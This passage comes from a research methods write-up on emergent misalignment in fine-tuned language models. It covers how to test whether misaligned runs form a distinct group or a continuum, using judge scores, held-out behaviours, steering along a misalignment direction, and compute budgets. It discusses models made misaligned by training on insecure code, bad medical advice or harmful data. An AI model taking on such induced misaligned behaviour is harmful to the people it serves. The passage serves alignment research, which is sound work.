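Domingues and colleagues get a finer score by averaging the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge gives each one. If the judge gives a 60% probability to 20 and a 40% probability to 40, the score is 28. With equal probabilities, it is 30. Their rule counts anything below 30 as misaligned, so it puts these two answers in different categories even though their continuous scores differ by only 2 points.

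The researcher would then compare the scores with simulated categorical and dimensional data, having stated in advance that an index between 0.40 and 0.60 is inconclusive. Running the whole analysis on models whose structure is partly known would also help. The results should look categorical for a deliberate mixture of models trained with two different recipes. If models are instead trained on gradually increasing shares of harmful data, the results should look dimensional, although a threshold in training could split those models into groups too.

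### Predicting new behaviour and intervening

A good fit to one set of indicators could still be an accident of those indicators, so the researcher should set aside at least one behaviour until the end. Let $G$ be 1 for runs classified as members of the taxon and 0 for the rest, and let $s$ be a run's average score on the original indicators. The held-out behaviour $D$ can then be fitted as

$$D=\alpha+\beta G+\gamma s.$$

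If there are two fairly uniform kinds, most of the predictive power should come from membership, so $\beta$ should be large and $\gamma$ small. If misalignment is a single dimension with a roughly linear effect on $D$, the score should predict $D$ well, and membership should add little. A taxon whose members vary would give an intermediate result, so this test can't replace the comparison with simulated data. The test should use new runs where possible, so that chance features of the original sample don't affect the result.

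Interventions can test whether the boundary is a property of the system. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* describes steering a model at a range of strengths by adding a direction associated with misalignment to its internal activity. If behaviour changes smoothly with strength, intermediate behaviour is at least possible. But steering acts on a finished model, so it can't show whether training would produce a model that behaves this way. To test that, researchers would have to retrain copies from intermediate checkpoints of several runs.

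### What cheaper studies lose

Nobody has done this, mainly because it takes so much computing. Domingues and colleagues say that training several seeds for each of their 104 combinations of model and dataset would have taken substantially more computing. If they had instead done 104 runs of one combination, their chance of missing a group that makes up 10% of runs would have been about 1 in 57,000. But they would have expected only about ten members of that group, too few for a taxometric analysis.

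Testing accounts for much of the expense. EMERGE has 3,202 items and collects ten answers to each free-form prompt, so 500 models could produce up to 16 million answers, each scored by two judges. Four indicators with 100 answers each would need only 200,000 answers for the same 500 models. A researcher could start with about 30 seeds and add more if the results look promising, provided that the later seeds are random and every run stays in the analysis. Following up only the most extreme models would leave out those in between and so create the gap the study is meant to test for.

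Small models make hundreds of runs practical, but they may not show the behaviour. For a study of small models, training on bad medical advice would be a better choice than training on insecure code, since it misaligned even the smallest model that Schreiber and Goldstein tested. But a split found in a small model might disappear in a larger one, or a new split might appear.

Adapters reduce the cost of fine-tuning a large model, but they limit how the model can change, and the Qwen3.8-27B result suggests this limit can matter a great deal. All the adapters for one model also share its pretraining. Giving the last layers new random weights, as Zhao and colleagues did, adds some variation, but the study then partly measures how well the model recovers from losing the trained weights in those layers.

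Using several pretrained models would help, but less than one would expect from the number of runs. Fine-tuning each of the ten PolyPythias models of one size 30 times would give 300 runs, which meets the published minimum. But if pretraining mostly determines the outcome, as Yang and Park found in their geography task, those runs are closer to ten independent cases, which would have a 35% chance of missing a group that makes up 10% of networks.
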